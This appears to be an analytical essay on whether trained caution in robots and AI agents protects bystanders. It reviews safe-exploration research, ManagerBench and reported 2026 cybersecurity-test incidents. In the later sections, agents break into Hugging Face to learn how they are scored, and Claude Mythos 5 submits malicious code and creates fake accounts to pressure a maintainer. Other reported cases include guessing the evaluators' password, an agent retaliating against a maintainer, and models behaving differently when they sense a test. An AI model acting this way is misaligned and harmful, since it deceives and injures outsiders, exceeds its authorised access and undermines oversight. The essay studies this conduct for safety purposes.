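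Cohen (2019), in *Organ Donor Intervention Trials and Risk to Bystanders*, discusses experiments on organ donors, where a treatment meant to improve a donor's kidney could also affect the heart, which goes to a patient outside the study. The research might also change which patients receive organs. Someone who waits longer for a liver has suffered no direct injury but could die from the delay, much like a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stationary robot.

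### Three principles for tests in public

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) proposes borrowing three rules from medicine and applying them to any technology whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental well-being, even when it works as intended. It does not call for randomised trials or for burdensome tests before every release. The case of a woman who has to use the pavement to reach her bus stop is a good test of each rule.

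Their first requirement is informed consent. Developers would have to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. This could work well for customers who drive cars with unfinished software. The woman walking to the bus might get only a sticker on the robot, which she can't read until the robot is beside her and a blind man can't read at all. Walking past the sticker doesn't show that she agreed, and it would not ordinarily give the firm an assumption-of-risk defence in court.

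The firm could make opting out more realistic by keeping robots off one of two parallel streets, or off the pavement before nine in the morning. She could then avoid them with little inconvenience. If the only alternative were a ten-minute detour, she would have to give up her own time to avoid the firm's experiment.

Under the next rule, on the standard of care, medical researchers may not withhold an effective treatment to test a new one unless the evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. Millar and Heppner apply this to the Uber crash in Tempe, where Volvo's emergency braking was the existing standard and Uber had switched it off. Of their proposals, this one helps the pedestrian most, because it protects her without requiring her to know or do anything.

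Delivery robots have no equally clear standard, but the firm could use its current policy, or a careful courier on foot, for comparison. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the robot to try a manoeuvre that looks more dangerous for her just to learn from it. It would still allow some exploration. If the evidence suggests that passing a group on the left is as safe as passing on the right, the robot may try the left to find out which is faster.

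Finally, developers would report adverse events. Drug companies must report serious reactions, and in practice consumers also hear about effects as minor as a dry mouth. Robot developers would likewise report minor events, such as people having to jump aside. Millar and Heppner suggest that an industry could agree on a level of harm at which testing must stop. This would protect people who have not yet encountered the robot, but not the person whose injury ended the testing.

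### Permits and repayment

If individuals can't consent to a test, perhaps their community can, through elected officials who issue a permit. Goedicke and colleagues defend a version of this idea by comparing road tests with emergency medicine. An unconscious patient can't agree to try a new device, so American rules let a review board approve some emergency studies if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by public authorities meets many of the same aims, provided the companies running the tests give those authorities enough data to make an informed decision.

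The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the American rules for emergency drug and device trials also require a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, who may die without the treatment. The woman at the bus stop doesn't need a robot to pass her. She may also be a visitor, a child or a resident who voted against the officials who issued the permit.

A permit prevents any one bystander from vetoing an experiment, just as cities set speed limits without asking every pedestrian. It is a much weaker justification for concentrating the danger. A majority could follow the correct procedure and still vote to test robots only in a poor district on the edge of town, which Hansson's demand for an equitable system would rule out.

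Goedicke and colleagues don't rely on permits alone. They argue that a company which puts the public at risk to develop its own product owes the public some immediate benefit in return, and they propose that it pay in data. The amount would depend on what had happened:

| Event | What the company would share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Information on interactions with other road users and on street conditions, such as potholes or pedestrian counts | Close to real time |
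| A test driver takes over | Enough detail for other companies to reconstruct the situation | Within one to two weeks |
| A collision | As much as possible | Within one to two weeks |

An independent organisation would manage the data, as the non-profit company MITRE does for aviation safety in the United States. Existing reporting rules often produce much less useful data. California requires companies to report when a test driver takes over, but Goedicke and colleagues found many of Waymo's descriptions too vague to analyse. Sweden gave companies a year to report an incident and let them decide which data were relevant.

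Sharing records could reduce the danger to pedestrians. Suppose five firms each need ten encounters with a certain kind of crossing before their robots handle it safely. If they learn separately, people at such crossings face 50 risky encounters. If the first firm's records are good enough for the others to learn from, ten might be enough. Protecting pedestrians in this way is a better reason to share than repaying them for the risk.

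Shared data, such as a map of potholes, benefits the whole city but doesn't adequately repay a woman whose wrist was broken. Goedicke and colleagues themselves describe data sharing as an imperfect proxy for informed consent. Endörfer expects compensation to play an important part when a risky activity is too beneficial to ban. The firm could owe the city data for the risk and also owe the injured woman money for the harm. It would also need to protect her privacy, since some of the data it shares would be recordings of people like her.

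### Starting with a few

Regulated sciences also limit experimental harm by exposing very few people at first. Åslund and Lomuscio (2024), in *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance*, build this practice into a reinforcement-learning agent. One of their models is a drug trial in which researchers begin with three participants, wait for side effects, and add more people only if none is serious enough to stop the trial.

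They divide the agent's world into "cells", which might be people or separate regions. The agent acts in each cell, and what it learns in one helps it predict the others. "Regulators", such as a drug agency or a website's moderators, report that a cell is safe or unsafe, or report nothing. Society then sets three limits: how long the agent must wait for side effects, how many cells may suffer them, and which classes of people the limit covers, such as children or those who have consented. In their experiments, the rule was

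P(at least one cell is unsafe two steps from now) ≤ 0.5

The agent begins with a policy known to be safe, such as a standard treatment. When it finds a policy that should earn more, it switches one cell at a time and keeps each switch only if the limit would still hold under the worst model of the world consistent with its data. The agent also avoids actions that could lead to a state the regulators have called unsafe, and earns a bonus for exploring states they have not yet reported on. Åslund and Lomuscio prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limits throughout learning.

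They tested it on a toy recommendation system whose three cells were an ordinary user, a child and a moderator. The most extreme content earned the highest reward and was the most likely to be reported as unsafe. When users could recover from extreme views, the share of people in an unsafe state started low and fell further. The agent was the only one tested that converged on the best policy, though it learned more slowly at first than one existing safe method. When extreme views were permanent, the share of people in an unsafe state did not fall, but it stayed within the limit.

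A 50 per cent chance of harming at least one person in three would be intolerable on a pavement, but the limit is an input, so a city could choose a much stricter one. Limits can also differ between classes, which is more useful. The delivery firm could tolerate some risk at a site with consenting volunteers and almost none on ordinary streets. Because learning carries over between cells, the robot could try a manoeuvre among the volunteers before using it on the street.

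The model assumes that what the agent does in one cell has no effect on another, which is a serious gap for bystanders. If each cell is a person, the model can't represent a Zika volunteer infecting a partner, or a robot making one pedestrian step back into another. The firm could use whole streets as cells, which would keep most knock-on effects inside a single cell. But a regulator who reported only that a street was unsafe would not reveal whether the robot had hurt a volunteer or a passer-by. The model also requires regulators to notice harm and agree about it, and Åslund and Lomuscio call the assumption of agreement a strong one.

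Small pilots miss rare harms. If a manoeuvre injures one person in a thousand, a firm would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one injury, so the rare dangers will mostly appear after the firm has expanded to ordinary streets.

### Sharing out the risk

Even when nobody can consent, the firm can decide how to spread the risk. Suppose it makes 12,000 exploratory trips a year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting a shopkeeper standing in his doorway. If every trip passes the newsagent, he has an 11 per cent chance of being hit that year. If the firm spreads the trips evenly over 50 streets with one such shopkeeper each, no shopkeeper's chance exceeds 0.24 per cent. The expected number of collisions is 0.12 either way, so the expected total gives the firm no reason to prefer the second plan, but Hansson's rule does.

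Equal numbers of trips aren't always fair, though. Frail people are more easily hurt, so the firm should send fewer experimental trips past a care home than past a university. It also matters who uses the service, because a street where half the households order by robot gets something in return for its share of the risk, unlike a street the robot only passes through.

Software can change these shares without anyone deciding that it should. In a conventional trial, a researcher usually decides in advance how to assign people to treatments and can check whether one group is bearing most of the risk. Bird and colleagues described systems that experiment on their users automatically, adjusting what each person gets as results come in, and warned that some of the usual safeguards may be hard to apply to them. If the firm's software sends most of its experimental trips down one street, that may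 be a by-product of its search for faster deliveries.

Raghavan and colleagues found another way this can happen, in which serving a majority makes exploration worse for a minority. In a simpler, invented case, a robot scores each route by its average reward so far plus a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that route, and takes the route with the highest score. The bonus makes it try routes it knows little about. In the south of the city, it can use the main road, which earns 0.6 on average, or a lane past a care home, which earns 0.5. In the north it can use only the main road, and its experience there counts towards the main road's score everywhere.

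| | South alone | After 10,000 trips in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Main road's score | 0.80 after 25 trips | 0.61 |
| Lane's score | 0.80 after 11 trips | Above 0.61 until the 83rd trip |
| Trips down the lane in the first 36 southern deliveries | 11 | 36 |

If the robot serves only the south, it is uncertain about both routes and divides its trips between them. If it has already served the north, it knows the main road thoroughly, and nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the lane. It therefore sends all of the first 83 southern deliveries down the lane. Southern customers get slower service than they would have if the north had never signed up.

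The northern trips mostly make the burden come sooner. Without them, the southern robot would also reach 83 trips down the lane, but only after about 10,000 on the main road. The timing still matters to people at the care home, because they meet the robot far more often in its first weeks, when it is clumsiest. Experience from elsewhere could also help them. If the robot had already tried a similar lane in the north, it would have much less to learn in the south.

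The people at the care home may not be customers, so a firm that checked only whether northern and southern customers received equally good service would overlook them. To include them, the firm would have to count how many exploratory trips pass each door and set a weekly limit per door.

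## Whether trained caution extends to bystanders

A weekly limit on trips past each door would protect people at the care home whatever the robot had learned. The firm might also hope that training had made the robot careful around everyone, which would protect people at doors where nobody had thought to set a limit. The robot's record may not show whether this has happened, because a robot that protects only itself can behave identically.

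### Two rules that earn the same score

Suppose the firm trains its robot in a simulator where every collision damages the robot, injures a person, and lowers the score by 100 points. With enough practice, the robot stops colliding. It may have learned "avoid damage to myself" or "avoid damage to anyone". The two rules lead to the same actions in this simulator, so the score does not favour either one.

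Adding bollards that damage only the robot wouldn't distinguish the two rules, because a robot following either one would avoid them. The rules lead to different behavior only when a collision would hurt the person but not the robot, as could happen if it rolled over someone's foot and broke a toe.

Training could include such cases and still have little effect, because they are rare. Suppose a robot that protects only itself injures somebody in this way once in 10,000 trips. If the firm deducts 100 points per injury, the wider rule would save the robot an average of 0.01 points per trip. But if watching out for feet slowed each trip by a fifth of a second, and the robot lost a tenth of a point per second, it would also lose 0.02 points per trip. Training would then favour the narrower rule. To reverse this, the firm would have to deduct more than 200 points per injury, and no deduction would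 help if the robot's sensors never registered the foot.

When both rules fit the training data equally well, the agent probably learns whichever is easier to pick up. The robot's motion sensor registers a jolt to its frame at once, but a stranger's broken toe leaves hardly any trace in the data. That seems to favour the narrower rule of avoiding harm only to the robot, though a camera that recognises people could make the broader rule easier to learn.

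A robot following the narrower rule can also look considerate. If everyone in the simulator was solid enough to dent the robot, it will have learned that touching people damages it, and it will keep clear of the old man too. But if the firm then fits a rubber bumper and the robot learns that contact no longer damages it, the narrower rule gives it no reason to avoid his feet. A robot with the wider rule would stay careful, at least until further training on repair costs alone gradually removed the habit.

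### A test that separates the two harms

An experimenter could test which rule a robot had learned by varying its own damage and the person's injury independently. She would first train it in a simulator where each encounter hurt both the robot and the person or neither. Next she would fit the bumper and let the robot touch padded posts, so that it learned that soft contact no longer damages it. She would then measure how far it detoured to avoid each kind of obstacle.

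If an injury and a dent are equally serious, the two rules predict different detours:

| Obstacle | Robot damaged? | Person injured? | Detour under "myself" | Detour under "anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block | No | No | None | None |
| Steel post | Yes | No | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Person pushing a steel trolley | Yes | Yes | 8 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Person on foot | No | Yes | None | 8 seconds |

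A real agent would probably fall somewhere in between. If it accepted 8 seconds of delay to avoid the post but only 2 to avoid the person on foot, it would have learned a harm weight of 2/8, or 0.25, for people. The experimenter could repeat the last row with an engineer, a customer and a stranger to see whether the weight depended on who was in the way. She would also need to check that the robot's sensors could distinguish a person from a foam block, because otherwise a weight of zero might only mean that the robot couldn't tell them apart.

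Li and Okhrin's driving simulations come fairly close to testing whether trained caution extends to bystanders. Training an agent to limit only its own risk also protected others, but Li and Okhrin did not then test the agent on collisions that would hurt only the other party.

### Moving a safety signal to a new task

Another hope is that an agent needs to learn about harm only once. Ray and colleagues conjecture that "don'ts" are easier to reuse, and they give an example from manufacturing. A reward for assembling widgets may help little with assembling "doodads", but a constraint against physically striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

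The conjecture is plausible, but it covers changes in the task, not in who might be harmed. A cost function learned only from factory workers in yellow vests might transfer perfectly to a second production line and still assign no cost to hitting a passer-by in a dark coat. A robot that reuses the cost function also has to learn which of its new manoeuvres strike people.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) reports an early experiment on transfer between tasks in SafeLife, a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent has to remove unwanted red cells ("prune") or build patterns on blue squares ("append") without disturbing the other patterns. In the "still" worlds nothing changes unless the agent interferes,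 while patterns in the "dynamic" worlds also change by themselves. A disturbed pattern can keep changing after the agent has finished, so the software runs the grid for a while longer before measuring side effects.

SARL trains two agents. The task agent learns from the reward, and a "virtual safe agent" learns only from the side-effect signal. In each state, both assign a probability to every possible action, and the task agent tries to minimise

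task loss + β × distance between the two sets of probabilities

where β sets how strongly the safe agent pulls on the other. Suppose the task agent gives moving forward, turning and waiting probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the safe agent gives them 10, 20 and 70. On one of the two distance measures they used, these are 0.25 apart on a scale that ends at 0.69. The task agent can reduce the gap by moving forward less often and waiting more.

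Miret and colleagues then took a safe agent trained on one task and reused it on others without further training. In the still worlds, this worked about as well as training a new safe agent from scratch. It also matched or beat a simple side-effect penalty on speed and task performance, though in one of the pruning tests the penalty caused slightly fewer side effects. They tracked the best policy from each training run and reported what they judged to be the best cases, so the figures are closer to the method's best performance than to its typical performance.

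The experiment is decent evidence that a safety signal can persist beyond the task on which an agent learned it. But the safe agent learned from damage to cell patterns from the start, so the experiment did not test whether an agent that learns to avoid harm to itself will also avoid harming others. The patterns also had no separate owners, whereas on a street the agent would have to treat a neighbour's fence as carefully as its owner's.

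### People against business goals

Unlike a robot, a language model has no body to damage, so almost any harm it does, through its text or tools such as a web browser, falls on people or organisations. It could still learn a rule that is too narrow. "Avoid harm that my user would object to" and "avoid harm to anyone" lead to the same behaviour as long as users object to every harm, but not when an action would benefit the user and harm an outsider.

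*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choices of roughly this kind. A model acts as a manager with a goal, such as raising a farm's crop yield, and has to choose between an option that meets the goal but harms people and one that performs worse but harms nobody. The harms include minor injuries, job losses, identity theft, eviction and depression. The scenarios describe the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, and mention that competitors already accept it. The model often has a stake too, such as avoiding shutdown.

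A comparison set swaps the people for cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture and makes the benefit clearly greater than the damage, so a sensible manager should accept the damage. Simhi and colleagues used 1,428 scenarios about people and 1,012 about objects.

The last column below is the first minus the second, which is how much more often a model protected people than furniture. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

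| Model | Avoided harm to people | Avoided harm to objects, or gave no clear answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 87.2% | 9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 55.9% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 15.4% | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 2.7% | 41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.5% | 2.6% | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.9% | 1.7% | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 protected people best, but it protected furniture almost as often. Its behaviour fits a rule like "avoid any option that somebody describes as damaging" nearly as well as a concern for people. The distinction made little difference to the people in these scenarios because a harmless option was always available. It would matter if every option did some harm and the model had to choose between breaking a chair and breaking someone's wrist. GPT-4o distinguished people from furniture far more clearly but still chose to harm people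 more than half the time.

The models that chose harm could generally recognise it, since their assessments agreed with people's when Simhi and colleagues asked them directly. All the models became more careful when the harmful option affected 15 per cent of people instead of 5. But a prompt stressing the importance of the goal cut some models' safety scores by more than ten percentage points.

The victims in the farming example are workers on the farm, who didn't choose the goal but aren't passing strangers either. The benchmark doesn't compare them with the model's user or with people outside the business, but it could with small changes. In different versions of the scenario, the same spray could irritate the skin of the manager using the model, a farmhand, or a family living downwind. If the model protected the manager more often than the family at equal yields, its training would have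 taught it to favour its user.

### Safety that survives more training

A model's caution also has to persist through later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open models first to act safely and then to be more helpful. He trained them on half of ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, and tested them on the other half. Another language model scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3.

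Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

For example, if the three scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, in the order they appear, the result would be 1.26/1.5, or 84 per cent, which was also his actual average. This is encouraging, because earlier experiments with chat models had often found that later training reduced safety. But he also found that configurations that made the models safer generally made them less helpful, even though some of the training examples scored well on both.

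The tasks differ in who could be harmed. In one, a clinician's vague request could lead to the wrong drug dose for a patient. In another, the agent could delete the user's important files, and in a third it has to send firefighters to a burning building. The safety score combines all of these. If half the safety gains concerned users and half concerned outsiders, keeping 84 per cent of the gains overall could mean keeping all of those for users and only 68 per cent of those for outsiders.

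The scoring also favors agents that consult the user. An agent gets the lowest safety score for actions that probably caused severe harm "without seeking User's permission or confirmation". Plaut notes that an agent can usually get a perfect safety score by gathering information and presenting the user with options. This works well when the user's own files are at stake. But it protects the patient only if the clinician notices the mistake, and a user who stands to gain from harming a stranger could approve the action. Training on this score might therefore teach an agent to ask its user first, even when someone else bears the risk.

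An agent may also harm outsiders without knowing they exist. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that did one another unreviewed favours on tasks containing a trap. They found that 43.7 per cent of these favours harmed an absent team, but by default nobody had told the agents about that harm.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the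 attack.

This looks a lot like exploration that harms a bystander, because the agents intruded on an outside organisation, Hugging Face, partly to learn what would earn them a good score. A single agent that explored too far would have been easier for Hugging Face to deal with than 700 that shared what they found.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

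UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. The attempt failed and AISI found no real-world harm, though Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The finding of no harm seems a little generous, because Mythos 5 had used several fake identities to lie to the maintainer, who was in much the same position as the man who jumped out of the delivery robot's way.

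The software developer Simon Willison found the models' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had left them online with the safeguards off. The Record reported that AISI accepted that its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". AISI was partly responsible, because it put the maintainer within the model's reach. But removing the barriers also made the incident unusually informative about trained caution, since little else protected the maintainer.

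### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced its misleading references to personas, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, using simulated tools with no internet connection.

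The clarifications changed the model's answers when the researchers asked it about the situation separately. After about four clarifications, most of its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in every replay.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. The explicit prohibition therefore protected the maintainer far more than information that he or she was real. This behavior is closer to the rule "stay within my instructions" than to "avoid harm to anyone". The first rule protects a person only if someone has remembered to put them off limits.

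Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

The models often did not mention the danger in their written reasoning. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers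 listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

### Better results from newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a broader test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped short, the main reason found in its chain of thought.

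| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
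| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but an outsider should find Opus 5.5's result more reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so it might do more harm if it became more capable. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it used up its working memory before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

"Out of scope or harmful" combines the two rules that a bystander would most want to distinguish. A model that stops because the maintainer is out of scope might go ahead if a user put the maintainer in scope, whereas one that stops because the maintainer would be hurt should still refuse. AISI could test which rule a model follows by running scenarios in which the user authorises an attack on someone who has clearly not agreed to it.

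Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI says it can't rule out that newer models were careful because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

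cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in Anthropic's audits, a model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how that awareness changes behaviour. If it makes models more careful, their test results overstate how much protection people will get in ordinary use.

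Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. When it reconstructed one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but the rate is still far higher than AISI's figures of 1 and 0.3 per cent for the same two models. The scenarios differed, so neither pair of numbers reliably predicts the risk to a stranger on the internet.

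### Why Mythos 5 continued the attack

Suppose a model weighed the danger to the maintainer explicitly. Let q be its estimate of the probability that the maintainer is real, L the harm to a real maintainer, w the harm weight it gives that person and B the value it places on finishing the task. It would attack if

w × q × L < B

Say B is 1 and L is 100. If the model thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the maintainer is real (q is 0.05), it will attack if w is below 0.2. At 95 per cent, it will attack only if w is below about 0.011. So a mistaken belief that the world is simulated can explain an attack by itself only if the model is very confident or has a lot to gain. Otherwise the maintainer's weight must also be low. In its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic tells Claude that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". This in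 effect asks Claude to keep q from falling too close to zero.

Real models probably don't calculate like this, but the inequality helps sort the evidence. AISI's clarifications should have raised q, and the model's answers suggest they did. The attack rate stayed the same, which points to a low w, a high B, or the model reasoning with a different q during the task than in its answers.

Anthropic's September assessment favours a mixture of these. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. Mythos 5 also noted several times in its reasoning that the next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Clearer evidence that the environment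 was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief therefore mattered when the evidence left no doubt, but otherwise the model seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

Anthropic also describes an internal research model that stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its caution in the original run may have been luck.

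Training for reward could explain why finishing the task mattered so much. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because acting on them let the models complete more tasks. If an exercise rewards capturing the flag and doesn't penalise deceiving a stranger, a model that persuades itself the stranger is fictional will score at least as well as one that checks. The Hugging Face agents' interest in how they were scored also fits this account. But Anthropic did not find a single cause in its own training. It saw biased reasoning in some reinforcement-learning runs, but the rate did not rise during training, as one would expect it to if the exercises directly rewarded such reasoning.

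Reward-seeking also explains only one side of the inequality. It can raise B, but if training attached a large enough penalty to harming outsiders, that penalty could still restrain a strongly reward-seeking model. The delivery robot had no such penalty, because its reward counted only parcels and seconds.

The 16 clarifications best fit a model that gives little weight to outsiders, but no experiment has shown that the problem was specific to outsiders. Mythos 5 may have given little weight to anyone who was in the way of capturing the flag. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of eight other runs it repeatedly tried to guess the password of the evaluation computer, which belonged to the people running the test. That suggests a more general recklessness. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise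 allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Permission clearly affected its behaviour, but the people running an exercise can't consent on behalf of a company that doesn't know about it.

A belief that everything is a test also can't explain every such case. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that, in ordinary use, published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code. One case is little evidence of how common the problem is. But rejecting bad code is part of a maintainer's job, and he hadn't agreed to deal with an agent that would retaliate, just as the woman at the bus stop hadn't agreed to be in a robot trial.

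AISI could adapt its replays to test whether Mythos 5 is reckless in general or just gives too little weight to harm to outsiders. It could keep the task, the obstacle and the likely damage the same, and change only whose project the model would have to attack: an unrelated maintainer's, an AISI researcher's, or the user's. If Mythos 5 attacked all three equally often, it would have learned too little caution about anyone. If it attacked the maintainer's project but not the user's, it would have learned to be cautious only about harming the people it worked for.
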